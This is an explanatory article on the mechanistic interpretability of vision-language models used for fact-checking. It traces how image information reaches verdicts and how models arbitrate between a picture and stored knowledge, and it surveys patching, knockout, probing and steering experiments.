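# How vision-language models reach fact-checking verdicts: what mechanistic interpretability has found

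## How a vision-language model turns a picture and a claim into a verdict

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents, answer questions about charts and check facts. In fact-checking, the user supplies a picture, a claim and often some evidence, and the model replies with a verdict, which is a label such as supported, refuted or not enough information. The model's procedure for choosing a verdict comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the network's weights, usually billions of them, until its answers fit the training data, and nobody can read the resulting procedure directly off the weights.

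Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover this procedure from a network's weights and the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, including on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. For an automated fact-checker, the obvious thing to find out is what a verdict was based on, although researchers disagree about how much trust such knowledge would justify.

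### A flood photograph with a false caption

In an invented example, a photograph shows a street under brown water, with cars submerged to the door handles and a shop sign above them. A press photographer took it eight years ago. Yesterday a river flooded a different city, and someone posts the old photograph with a caption giving that city's name and yesterday's date. The photograph is unaltered and yesterday's flood did happen, but the caption falsely connects the two.

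Real cases look much the same. After the Nepal floods of August 2026, Nicholas reported for the Australian fact-checking desk AAP FactCheck that circulating images were either AI-generated or showed floods in other countries (*Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*). Anika K (2026) traced other supposed visuals of the Nepal floods to older, unrelated events for the Indian news site The Quint (*Fact-Check*).

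Four sources of information can affect the verdict on the flood photograph. The image shows water, cars and a sign. The claim gives a city and a date. Retrieved evidence is what a search has found and added to the prompt, here an eight-year-old news page with the same photograph. Stored knowledge is what the model learned in training and holds in its weights, for instance that the second city lies on a river, or that old flood pictures tend to resurface after new floods. A model's prior is the answer it favours from stored knowledge when it gets no image. An input contains a conflict when two of these sources support different answers.

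The flood photograph and its caption do not visibly conflict, since both concern a flooded street and the image does not show the date. Even a model that perceived the image perfectly could not settle the claim from it unless the shop sign revealed the location. The right verdict is "not enough information" without the news page and "refuted" with it. Many laboratory experiments use an easier kind of conflict, which the picture alone can settle. For example, *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) uses an image of a pirate with an eagle on the shoulder, where a model's prior favours a parrot.

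According to Drchal (2026) in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, the truth of an image-text claim depends on the statement itself, the contents of the images, whether they are authentic or edited, and whether they appear in the right context. Drchal's system came third in the most realistic competition on this task so far. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, built the competition from 1,297 claims in published fact-checks. Each system has to find evidence and then choose one of four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting/cherry-picking. A verdict earns credit only if its evidence passes a quality threshold. On that measure, the winning system scored 0.5455 and the organisers' baseline 0.1136. Fact-checkers used reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture on the web and would expose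 the flood photograph, for about half of the training claims and two thirds of the test claims.

Other researchers use simpler labels. *MFC-Bench* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests VLMs on three yes-or-no questions: whether anyone has manipulated the content, whether the claim matches its image, and whether the claim is true, judging by the image. The flood photograph falls under the second question. The third test counts every claim that the image fails to support as refuted, so a picture of some plants "refutes" a statement about how elephants regard humans. A "no" in that test can mean either that the picture contradicts the claim or that it is irrelevant to the claim. The three-way choice between supported, refuted and not enough information separates these two cases.

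### From pixels to a probability

Suppose a VLM receives the flood photograph, the caption, the text of the news page and an instruction to answer with one of the three labels. The input runs through the network once, in what researchers call a forward pass. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model of the most common type, which has three parts: an image encoder, a connector and a language model.

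The image encoder cuts the photograph into small squares, called patches, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that several layers of processing then mix information between the patches, so that each vector reflects its patch's surroundings as well as its own pixels. The vector for a plain brown patch can therefore come to represent water in a street. The number of patches depends on the image's resolution, and the lettering on the shop sign may be readable only at a higher one. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) cut an image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches 14 pixels wide, which gave a 16 by 16 grid of 256 vectors. For their final tests, they doubled the image's width and height and got 1,024 vectors, because reading text and charts needs fine detail.

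The connector translates these vectors into the format of the language model. In Qwen3-VL it is a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of matrix multiplications with a nonlinear step in between. It merges each block of two by two neighbouring vectors into one, so a grid of 256 would shrink to 64. The resulting vectors are called image tokens, and each stands for one part of the image. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the process in notation. An encoder E maps the image x to patch vectors V = E(x), a connector P maps those to Z = P(V), and the language model receives the joined sequence [Z; emb(q)], where emb(q) is the vectors for the question's words. The language model handles the image tokens "exactly as if they were token embeddings". In those experiments the researchers trained only the connector and left a ready-made encoder and a text-only language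 model unchanged, so a good translation can be enough for a language model to answer questions about pictures. Other developers go on to train all the parts together, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL.

Inside the language model, the flood prompt is now one long row of positions: image tokens, then the tokens of the caption, the news page and the instruction. A text token is a word or a piece of one. Each position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

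new hidden state = old hidden state + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The hidden state is the value of the stream at one position after one layer. An attention head copies information between positions. It computes a weight for every position it has access to and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the stream at the current position. The MLP works on each position separately. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work which found that MLPs in the middle layers of language models are important for recalling facts.

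In most of these models, text tokens receive information only from earlier positions, and image tokens receive none from later text. If the photograph comes before the caption, the caption therefore can't influence the image tokens, and the model has to compare the two at the text positions. In a successful run on the flood case, heads at the caption's tokens might copy "flooded street" from the image tokens, while other heads bring together the news page's date and the caption's date. The residual stream at the last position of the prompt, the answer position, would then contain the mismatch between the dates. The architecture allows such a run but does not guarantee it, and it also allows runs in which no information from the image tokens reaches the answer position.

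After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the answer position by its output matrix to get a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The example below uses invented logits for the three verdicts and ignores the rest of the vocabulary, which gives a sum of 11.21.

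| Verdict | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 |
| Supported | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Not enough information | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |

The model would most likely print "refuted". Researchers often work with the margin instead, which is the logit of one answer minus the logit of its rival. Here the margin for refuted over supported is 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. The margin shows changes too small to alter the verdict. If blurring the photograph lowered the logit for "refuted" to 1.4, the verdict would stay the same, but the margin would fall to 0.4. The margin also doesn't depend on the third answer's logit, which affects every probability in the table. Vankadaru and DuTell take the logit of the answer that the image supports minus the logit of the answer that the prior supports. To measure the strength of the prior, they run the model without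 the image and subtract in the opposite order.

This description simplifies two things. A label such as "not enough information" takes several tokens, and the first may not distinguish it from other labels, so comparing labels carefully means adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each one. Some models, including one version of Qwen3-VL, write a line of reasoning before they answer. The last position of the prompt then predicts the first word of the reasoning, and the verdict comes many forward passes later.

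### Five ways for an image to enter the language model

The route just described, with projected image tokens, is the most common one, though versions differ in how much they compress the image. LLaVA, a family of open models, keeps one token for each patch, whereas the Qwen models merge four patches into one token, as *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) explains. Qwen3-VL also uses a method called DeepStack, which takes features from three levels of the image encoder and adds them to the hidden states of the language model's first three layers. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares three implementations of this idea and finds that they add different things. The original DeepStack adds close-up crops, which for square photographs have four times as many tokens as the main view. Qwen3-VL adds features for the same grid of patches as the main tokens, taken from other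 depths of the encoder. An experiment that replaces the image tokens at the input of such a model therefore does not replace everything that the image contributes.

A Q-Former or a resampler compresses the picture more heavily. It has a fixed number of learned query vectors, each of which gathers information from all the patches, so the language model gets the same number of tokens whatever the size of the picture. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a Q-Former, as *When LLaVA Meets Objects* (2026) notes, and Idefics2 uses a resampler. According to *Resolution Meets Reduction* (2026), this compression loses the spatial layout. A researcher can point to the few tokens in LLaVA that cover the shop sign in the flood photograph, but in InstructBLIP no token corresponds to that part of the picture, and information about the sign may be spread across several tokens.

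With cross-attention, the image features stay outside the text sequence instead of joining it as tokens, and extra layers in the language model let the text positions draw on them. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives Flamingo as the typical example. According to *Parameter Efficient Multimodal Instruction Tuning for Romanian Vision Language Models* (2025), Llama's vision models have these extra layers after every fourth ordinary attention layer. Image information can therefore enter at many depths, but only at those layers.

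Some developers drop the image encoder and feed raw patches to the language model. Fuyu-8B was an early example. Google's Gemma 4 12B takes patches of 48 by 48 pixels and, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), replaces an encoder of 550 million parameters with a single matrix multiplication of 35 million parameters. In *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026) gave this model 797 photographs, each with no caption, with a matching caption and with captions from other pictures. Gemma 4 12B places text before images, so the caption could have influenced the image tokens from the first layer on, but it had little effect until layer 12 of 48. Up to that layer, the similarity of the image tokens across captions stayed close to the maximum of 1.0, and after it the tokens diverged quickly. The first quarter of the network seems to do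 what a separate encoder does in other models, so layer 12 is a different stage of processing in this model than in LLaVA.

Brown and colleagues found that models without an encoder answered questions about images less accurately than models with one. They trained both kinds from scratch on the same data with the same total computation, and the gap remained even when they added as many parameters to the language model as the encoder had. The gap was widest on reading text and charts, which matters when a fact-check depends on the words on a shop sign.

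The remaining route, used for example by Emu3, is to turn the image into discrete tokens. A separate program assigns each small region of the picture the closest entry in a fixed list of codes, and these codes join the vocabulary alongside the words. Every later layer then receives image and text in the same form. Any detail the codes don't capture is lost before the language model starts. Vankadaru and DuTell include all five routes among their eleven models and find measurable differences in the depth at which evidence from the image reaches the answer position.

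### Why a correct verdict proves little about the picture

Whatever its architecture, a model can reach a correct verdict without comparing the picture with the claim. In the flood case, the news page refutes the caption without any help from the image tokens, and a model could also print "refuted" because dramatic pictures with urgent captions so often turn out to be false. Of the training claims that Cao and colleagues describe, 95.3% are labelled refuted, as are 78.1% of the test claims, so a program that always printed "refuted" would have a high raw accuracy without opening a file. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, withheld the images and videos from six benchmarks, and four leading models of the time kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, often while describing pictures that nobody had supplied. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports similar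 behaviour with blank images and with unrelated scans. The picture does matter on some tests. In *M2-Verify* (2026), a benchmark of scientific claims, GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 (which gives every class equal weight) on medical claims fell from 73.0% to 56.4% without the images. However, an older system, fine-tuned for the task, scored higher on general science without images (55.3%) than with them (52.1%). These comparisons measure what images add over a whole test set, but they cannot establish how a model reached its verdict on one photograph, where it may have had both a visual and a textual route to the same answer.

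### Present, sufficient, necessary

Researchers examine and alter a model's hidden states to find out which route it took. These methods can show that some information is present inside the model, that it is sufficient to change the answer, or that it is necessary for the answer. Much overclaiming comes from presenting one of these findings as another.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to test what information can be decoded from them. For the flood case, they might record hidden states from thousands of posts, label each post by whether its photograph is old, train a probe on these examples, and test it on new posts. If the probe classifies the new posts correctly, information correlated with the photograph's age is present at the layer and position where the states were recorded. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather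 than causes, so the model may not use this information. The probe may also be detecting something that accompanies age, such as low resolution, rather than age itself.

The logit lens shows how a model would rank possible output words if its computation stopped at a middle layer. It applies the output matrix, which the model normally uses only after the last layer, to the hidden state from that middle layer, and it needs no training. If "refuted" ranks first halfway through the network, the verdict is already present in a form close to the output. A low rank is weaker evidence that the verdict is absent because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, the logit lens captures only a hidden state's direct effect on the output and misses its effects through later layers.

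Activation patching replaces internal values in one run of a model with values saved from another. In the usual procedure, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one key fact, runs the model on one, and saves its internal values. The researcher then runs the model on the other prompt, overwrites selected values with the saved ones, and measures how much the logits change. In the flood case, the two prompts could differ only in the date on the news page. The "clean" page is eight years old and leads to "refuted", while the "corrupted" page carries yesterday's date and leads to "supported". Copying the clean hidden states at the date's tokens into the corrupted run shows whether they are sufficient to restore "refuted". Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and researchers often report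 the result as the share of the original difference that the patch restores. Copying in the opposite direction, which they call noising, shows whether the clean values are necessary to keep "refuted".

The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. Suppose the researcher left the news page alone and swapped the flood photograph for one of a dry street. The verdict would be "refuted" both times, so there would be almost no difference in the answer to trace. The model could still use images, since the same swap might change the verdict on a post without a news page. A patch can also restore the clean answer without showing where the information came from. Copying the final hidden state at the answer position always does this, because the logits depend only on that state.

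Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the verdict changes, it depended on that component. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. They consider both methods less precise than patching, because ablation deletes everything the component contributes. A head that seems to matter for dates may have supplied the information that the prompt is in English or asks for one of three labels.

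Steering adds a vector to the model's hidden states as it runs, to change its output. One way to get the vector is to average the hidden states on refuted claims and subtract the average on supported ones. If adding it changes the verdict from "supported" to "refuted", that shows the vector can change the answer, but not that the model relies on that direction without steering. A large enough vector can change the output through paths that ordinary inputs never use.

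A component can be sufficient without being necessary when others duplicate it, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) notes. Suppose the search returns two old news pages, either of which refutes the caption. Noising either page alone changes nothing, since the other remains, and a researcher who stopped there would conclude that neither page matters. Denoising either one restores the verdict. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this arrangement to an OR gate. In an AND gate, both inputs are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. Suppose the corrupted prompt lacks both the date in the caption and the date on the page. Restoring one date produces no contradiction, so denoising one at a time misses both, whereas noising either date in the original prompt removes the contradiction and shows that the date matters.

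Such gates matter in practice because researchers want to identify circuits, sets of connected components that together perform a recognisable function, and not just list the important parts. In 2025, Lin and colleagues still described extracting circuits from multimodal models as an open problem. Redundancy makes it harder, because language models contain backup heads that contribute little until researchers disable the head that normally performs the function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect on the logits, so ablation showed only about 30% of the original component's contribution.

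## How image information travels to the answer

Only attention heads move information between positions, so information about the flood photograph must reach the answer position either directly from the image tokens or through the text tokens in between. Researchers can find out which by blocking one of these routes and measuring how the answer changes.

### Closing a route

Researchers call this method attention knockout. An attention head converts raw scores into weights that add up to 1. To block a connection, the researcher sets its score to minus infinity before this conversion, so its weight becomes zero and the remaining weights grow in proportion. Suppose a head at the answer position gives weights of 0.5 to the image tokens, 0.3 to the caption and 0.2 to the instruction. Blocking the image would leave 0.6 for the caption and 0.4 for the instruction. The image tokens stay in the prompt,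 and every other position can still attend to them.

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied knockout to four LLaVA models. They took six types of question about photographs from the GQA dataset, for instance whether a door is made of wood or metal, or on which side of the bed it stands. They sampled about 920 questions per type and analysed only those that a model answered correctly. The picture always came before the question. For each layer, they blocked one connection in a window of nine layers around it and compared the probability of the correct answer before (p₁) and after (p₂):

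relative change = (p₂ − p₁) / p₁ × 100%

A fall from 0.80 to 0.32 counts as −60%, whether or not the model's answer changes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that image information moves first to the question tokens and from there to the answer position. In LLaVA-1.5-13b, which has 40 layers, stopping the answer position from attending to the image tokens made almost no difference for most question types. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image tokens lowered the answer's probability by about 60% on average in roughly the first five layers, and by about 21% around layer 10 for four of the six question types. Stopping the answer position from attending to the question tokens mattered mostly in the middle layers, where it lowered the probability by up to about 30% on questions about attributes such as material.

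They also separated the image tokens that cover the objects named in the question from the rest. The other tokens accounted for most of the early drop, and the object tokens for most of the later one. The question tokens therefore seem to receive general information about the picture first and details of the relevant objects a few layers later. At the answer position, the logit lens showed the probability of the correct word rising from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle of the network. The word was in lower case at that point, and later layers replaced it with the capitalised form that the model outputs.

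In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found further evidence that text tokens can hold a summary of the image. The models they tested still produced surprisingly detailed descriptions when they could directly access only the tokens of the request, not the image tokens.

In *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where image information passes to the text positions. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, setting the hidden states of all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. This nearly destroyed performance at a few early and middle layers but made little difference beyond layers 18 to 20. When they made Qwen2.5-VL answer from an intermediate layer, its accuracy was close to zero before layer 18 and rose after it. By that depth, which varies with the architecture, the text positions seem to hold most of what the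 answer needs from the image.

In several models, including LLaVA-1.5, accuracy dropped again when the researchers zeroed the image tokens at a late layer, around layer 29. Song, Li and colleagues interpret this drop as a "review", in which the model returns to the image before answering, but this is doubtful because zeroing the tokens a few layers earlier did little harm. If the zeros carry over into later layers, as they would in an ordinary residual stream, the earlier zeroing should also have removed the image information from layer 29. The zero vectors may instead have disturbed the computation.

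### A direct route and a route through the text

Earlier knockout experiments on object recognition suggested a different route, in which the answer position takes information directly from the image tokens. Knockout alone cannot settle this disagreement, because a model that loses one route may use another. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) similarly argues that the accuracy lost under knockout measures how sensitive the model is to losing access to the image, not how often it uses that access in a normal run.

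*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) therefore relied mainly on activation patching, using pairs of pictures with the same question but different answers. If copying the question tokens' states from one picture's run to the other's changes the answer, the answer depends on what those tokens have taken from the picture. The tasks were to recognise an object, say where it is in the picture, and state its position relative to another object. The table gives the share of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers that matched the answer from the copied text tokens when the image tokens supported a different one.

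| Task | Drawings of coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Relating two objects | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Locating one object | 0.0% | 89.9% |

When the model related two objects, the information left the image tokens in the middle layers, and swapping those tokens after that point no longer changed the answer. When it recognised an object, the question tokens had no effect on the answer at any layer. When it located an object, the information took the direct route in the drawings and the text route in photographs, perhaps because in a photograph the model first has to find the object among others. Listing the permitted answers in the prompt moved object recognition towards the text route, while rewording the question left the route unchanged. The pattern was the same in Qwen3-VL models of up to 32 billion parameters, and broadly similar in two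 other model families, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5.

This kind of patching makes the image tokens and text tokens carry conflicting information, so it shows which of them determines the answer when they conflict. In a normal run they carry matching information, and either might be enough. Two further experiments by Salazar and colleagues suggest that either is often enough. Blocking the answer position from the image tokens at every layer did not reduce Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy at recognising objects in photographs, although patching had shown that the model normally used this route. The researchers also replaced the photographs with random noise and inserted the question tokens' hidden states from runs with the real pictures. The model still named the right object in 81.9% of cases. The text tokens therefore hold a usable copy of the information even when that copy normally has no influence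 on the answer. The text route was much harder to replace for relations between objects in photographs, where blocking the question tokens from the image reduced accuracy by 34.9 percentage points.

The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B fit this account less well. Blocking its question tokens from the image reduced its accuracy at recognising simple shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score with no image, even though the direct route remained open. LLaVA models may depend more on the text route than newer models do, and they were the only family that Zhang and colleagues tested.

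The answer position may first receive an object's location in the picture, and only later a property such as its colour. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, showed Qwen2-VL-7B pictures of three coloured squares and asked for the colour of the square on one side of another. They then replaced the hidden state at the answer position with the one from a run with different colours and a different target square. Replacing it at layers up to 19 had no effect. At layers 20 to 22, the model named the colour of the square in the original picture that was in the same place as the other picture's target. From layer 23 on, it named the colour from the other picture. The model apparently determines which square the question is about and then retrieves its colour.

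Cui and colleagues also found that probes could decode the order of the objects from background tokens, not only from the tokens covering the objects. An object's identity seems to be stored more locally. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, replaced the tokens covering an object, about 8% of all image tokens, with an average vector. LLaVA-1.5-7B's success rate at naming the object fell from 58.1% to 19.4%. Replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it only to 56.6%.

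### The route of a yes-or-no verdict

The experiments closest to fact-checking verdicts test judgments about safety. Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026, *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*) asked models whether a request was safe given a picture, for example whether the user can cross the road now. They built 60 pairs of pictures that differ only in one small edited region, such as the colour of a traffic light, and 57 pairs of requests that differ in one word. The right verdict is "yes" for one item in each pair and "no" for the other.

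In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, patching showed the same sequence. In early layers, the tokens of the edited region had the most influence per token on the verdict. In middle layers, patching the text after the image could change the verdict. Patching the answer position had almost no effect until a layer between 54% and 70% of the way through the network. From that layer on, it restored the other verdict almost completely. Within each model, this layer was nearly the same whether the researchers had changed the image or the request.

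Knockout also suggested that image information reaches the answer through the text after the image. The researchers measured how much the yes-or-no margin differed between the two members of a pair. Preventing the answer position from attending to any image tokens, even in every layer at once, left at least 92% of that difference intact. Only 24–56% remained when the text after the image was prevented from attending to the image tokens.

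The models judged an unsafe picture to be safe in 78 cases. In 61 of them, the same model correctly answered a separate question about the hazard, such as whether the light was red. In nearly all of these 61 cases, the model had judged both pictures of the pair safe, and the researchers traced where it lost the information. The tokens of the edited region had changed as much as in successful cases. The text after the image had changed only 9–20% as much when the model was answering the safety question, compared with 75–85% when it was answering the question about the hazard. Strengthening the attention from this text to the most relevant image tokens corrected 32 of 59 such errors, while the same change in later layers corrected one. This is good evidence that these errors arise in the transfer of information from image to text, but the exact percentages are less certain because there were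 only 117 pairs.

In a fact-check, the text after the picture includes the claim. Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation with video in *From Vision to Language*. Two models had to choose between a true description and one with a single false detail, such as a girl walking on a path instead of a carpet. The researchers blocked different parts of the prompt from accessing the video in all layers at once. They found that visual information entered mainly at the tokens of the two descriptions. Nouns were especially important, and verbs mattered more when the false detail concerned the order of events.

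Only a few attention heads seem to carry most of the image information to the answer. Schaumlöffel and colleagues took 50 photographs and made a copy of each with one object painted out. They then transferred the output of a single head from the run with the object to the run without it, and measured how much of the lost performance this restored. Most heads restored nothing. The few that mattered were concentrated in layers 11 to 16 of the LLaVA models and layers 16 to 22 of InternVL3.5. Recognising an object and locating it depended on mostly different heads. The ten highest-ranked heads for each task had two in common in the LLaVA models and one in InternVL3.5.

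The researchers don't say how many heads a task needs, and any count would depend on how reliable the ranking score is. The safety experiments give a rough idea of scale. Blocking the 20 highest-ranked heads removed 33–59% of the difference between the two verdicts, so a substantial part remained. Blocking 20 random heads removed 2–9%.

### When the text comes before the image

When the picture comes before the question, the question cannot influence the image tokens. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put the question first. They gave Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 a question, such as how many shapes are red, followed by a drawing of several coloured shapes. They trained probes on the image tokens of each shape to predict whether the question was about that shape. The probes were near chance in early layers and most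 accurate in the middle to late layers.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the question with an empty prompt, a description of the shapes in the picture, or a description of shapes that were not in it. Probes trained on these runs with the original labels performed at chance in every layer. The probes therefore needed the question to succeed, and mentioning the shapes was not enough.

Song, Lepori and Pavlick tested whether the models use this information by steering their hidden states. They computed the average difference between a shape's hidden states when the question was about that shape and when it was not. Adding or subtracting this vector at a shape's tokens changed the answer in about 60% of counting cases and nearly all cases in the other two tasks. Random vectors of the same length were less effective. The steering vectors also worked on photographs. In later layers, an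 instruction to focus on shape strengthened the representation of shape more than that of colour, and an instruction to focus on colour did the opposite.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) found that four of five models answered worse when the question came before the image than when it came after. On NaturalBench, a benchmark that gives credit only if a model answers a whole group of related questions correctly, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.270 with the question first and 0.351 with it last. Putting the question first shifted the image tokens towards concepts in the question, but the model then made little direct use of the question itself at the answer position.

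A knockout experiment on 250 yes-or-no items supports this explanation. When the question came last, blocking the answer position from the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, while blocking it from the image did not lower it. The effect reversed when the question came first, with only the image block lowering accuracy, by 9.6 points. The model performed poorly on this task even without blocking, with accuracy below 60% in both orders. Repeating the question on both sides of the image recovered most of the loss.

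### What the routes would mean for the flood photograph

None of these experiments involved fact-checking, so applying their findings to the flood photograph is an inference. In the prompt described earlier, the photograph comes first, followed by the caption, the news page and the instruction to choose a verdict.

On the text route, the caption's tokens would take up information from the photograph before the prompt specifies what to check. The words for the flood might gather information about water and cars, and the city's name might gather information about the shop sign. Because the news page comes after the caption, the contradiction between the dates could form only at the tokens of the news page, at the instruction or at the answer position. Blocking attention from the answer position to the image tokens would then hardly affect the verdict. Blocking attention from all the text tokens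 to the image tokens could affect it, but only if the photograph contributes to the verdict, and it may not when the news page is in the prompt.

The text route is the better guess for a verdict, because a verdict requires a comparison and the prompt lists the permitted labels. In the experiments by Salazar and colleagues, tasks that involved a comparison used the text route, and listing the answers pushed recognition towards it. The text route also allows a failure like the one in the safety experiments, where a model reads the sign correctly when asked about it but doesn't take it into account in its verdict. On the direct route, the answer position would take the lettering on the sign straight from the image tokens in the later layers, which seems plausible if the user only asks what is written on the sign.

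If the user instead puts the caption before the photograph, the city's name might strengthen the representation of the sign in the image tokens. But the caption might then have less effect at the answer position, and the verdict could reflect little more than the presence of a flooded street. Repeating the caption after the photograph might prevent this. It is less clear whether a false caption placed first would also shift the image tokens towards its claim, for instance by making the street look more like one in the wrong city.

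## The attention heads that choose between the image and stored knowledge

At the answer position, information from the image and stored knowledge can support different answers. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that settle such conflicts. They conclude that models answer from the image by default, and use stored knowledge instead only when a small set of attention heads overrides the image. They have good evidence that these heads matter, but weaker evidence that the image is the default.

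### Blue strawberries and two questions

The pictures come from a dataset that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built for *Pixels Versus Priors*. They collected objects with a typical colour from a survey in which people listed the attributes of everyday things and from GPT-4o's suggestions. They found a photograph of each object on a white background and chose a colour that LLaVA-NeXT rated as unlikely for it. They recoloured the object by changing only the hue of its pixels, which keeps the texture and shading realistic. The public release, *Visual Counterfact*, includes a blue banana, red broccoli and a green Irish setter.

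Lietzow and colleagues started with 469 recoloured objects and dropped two, the radish and the spider, because their usual and altered colours overlapped. They asked two questions about each picture. For a blue strawberry, the right answer to "What color is this strawberry here?" is "blue", which comes from the picture. The right answer to "What color is a strawberry usually?" is "red", which comes from stored knowledge. They tested five models from three families: Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-NeXT with 7 billion, and PaliGemma 2 with 3 and 10 billion.

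All five models answered 86–96% of questions correctly when there was no conflict. On the "usually" question about a recoloured object, accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because the models often named the colour in the picture. Golovanevsky and colleagues had found the same weakness in three models, whose accuracy on a similar question fell from 84–87% with ordinary pictures to 38–47% with recoloured ones. The larger model did better within each family that Lietzow and colleagues tested, but size isn't the only factor, since the two models with 7 billion parameters scored 55.7% (Qwen2.5-VL) and 21.7% (LLaVA-NeXT).

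A fact-checker sometimes has to answer from the image and sometimes from stored knowledge. If someone posts the blue strawberry with the claim "strawberries are red", the claim is true whatever the picture shows, but "the strawberry in this picture is red" is false. The model has to work out from the wording which source to use, and these results suggest it will often use the picture when it shouldn't.

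Models also make the opposite error, and poor perception does not seem to explain it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models that sometimes wrongly named an object's usual colour instead of its colour in the picture. Probes could decode the picture's colour a tenth of the way through each network, with an AUROC above 0.86. The probes' confidence was almost the same whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

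### Swapping activations between the two questions

To trace how a model chooses between the image and stored knowledge, Lietzow and colleagues used only the items on which it answered both questions about the recoloured picture correctly. That left 73 to 212 of the 467 items, depending on the model. The experiments therefore explain how a model manages to answer from knowledge despite the picture, but they don't directly explain the more common case in which it fails to do so.

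For each item, the researchers ran the model once with each question and copied activations at the answer position from one run, the source, into the other, the target. They measured the margin as the logit of the usual colour minus the logit of the altered colour, and calculated how far the patch moved it:

restoration score = (patched margin − target margin) / (source margin − target margin)

Suppose the "here" question gives a margin of −2, which favours blue, and the "usually" question gives +4, which favours red. The researcher copies one component's activation from the "usually" run into the "here" run, and the margin rises to +1. The score is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5, so the patch has moved the margin halfway to its "usually" value. The margin is now positive, so the answer has also changed from blue to red. If the two margins had been −5 and +1, the same score would have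 meant a patched margin of −2, and the answer would have stayed blue. The researchers therefore also report the flip rate, the share of items on which the answer changes.

They patched activations from "usually" to "here" to test whether an activation is sufficient for the knowledge-based answer, and from "here" to "usually" to test whether it is necessary.

The researchers first patched the whole residual stream at the answer position, one layer at a time. At least 80% of the rise in the restoration score occurred within a window of 7 to 16 layers, which began between 52% and 76% of the way through the network. Patches from the "here" run took effect at earlier layers than patches from the "usually" run. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, patches from the "here" run flipped half of the answers by layer 18, and those from the "usually" run did so by layer 21. The gap was much wider in LLaVA-NeXT, where the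 corresponding layers were 12 and 31. Lietzow and colleagues take this as a first sign that visual information is available early and that knowledge needs extra computation.

Golovanevsky and colleagues found the opposite order with the logit lens. When they showed LLaVA-NeXT a recoloured object and asked what colour most such objects are, the usual colour became more probable first, and the picture's colour overtook it in the last layers. The two results are compatible because the logit lens detects only information already in the form of an output word, whereas a patch transfers everything that later layers can use. Another difference is that Golovanevsky and colleagues included the many items on which the image won. Still, the disagreement makes the order weak evidence about which source is the default.

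### Finding the heads and removing them

Applying the same patching procedure to one attention head at a time gives each head two average restoration scores, one for each direction. Most heads score close to zero on both. The researchers plotted the two scores against each other, used principal component analysis to find the line along which the heads differ most, and selected every head more than two standard deviations from the average along that line. They call a head "promoting" if patching it moves the answer towards the source run, and "suppressing" if it moves the answer away.

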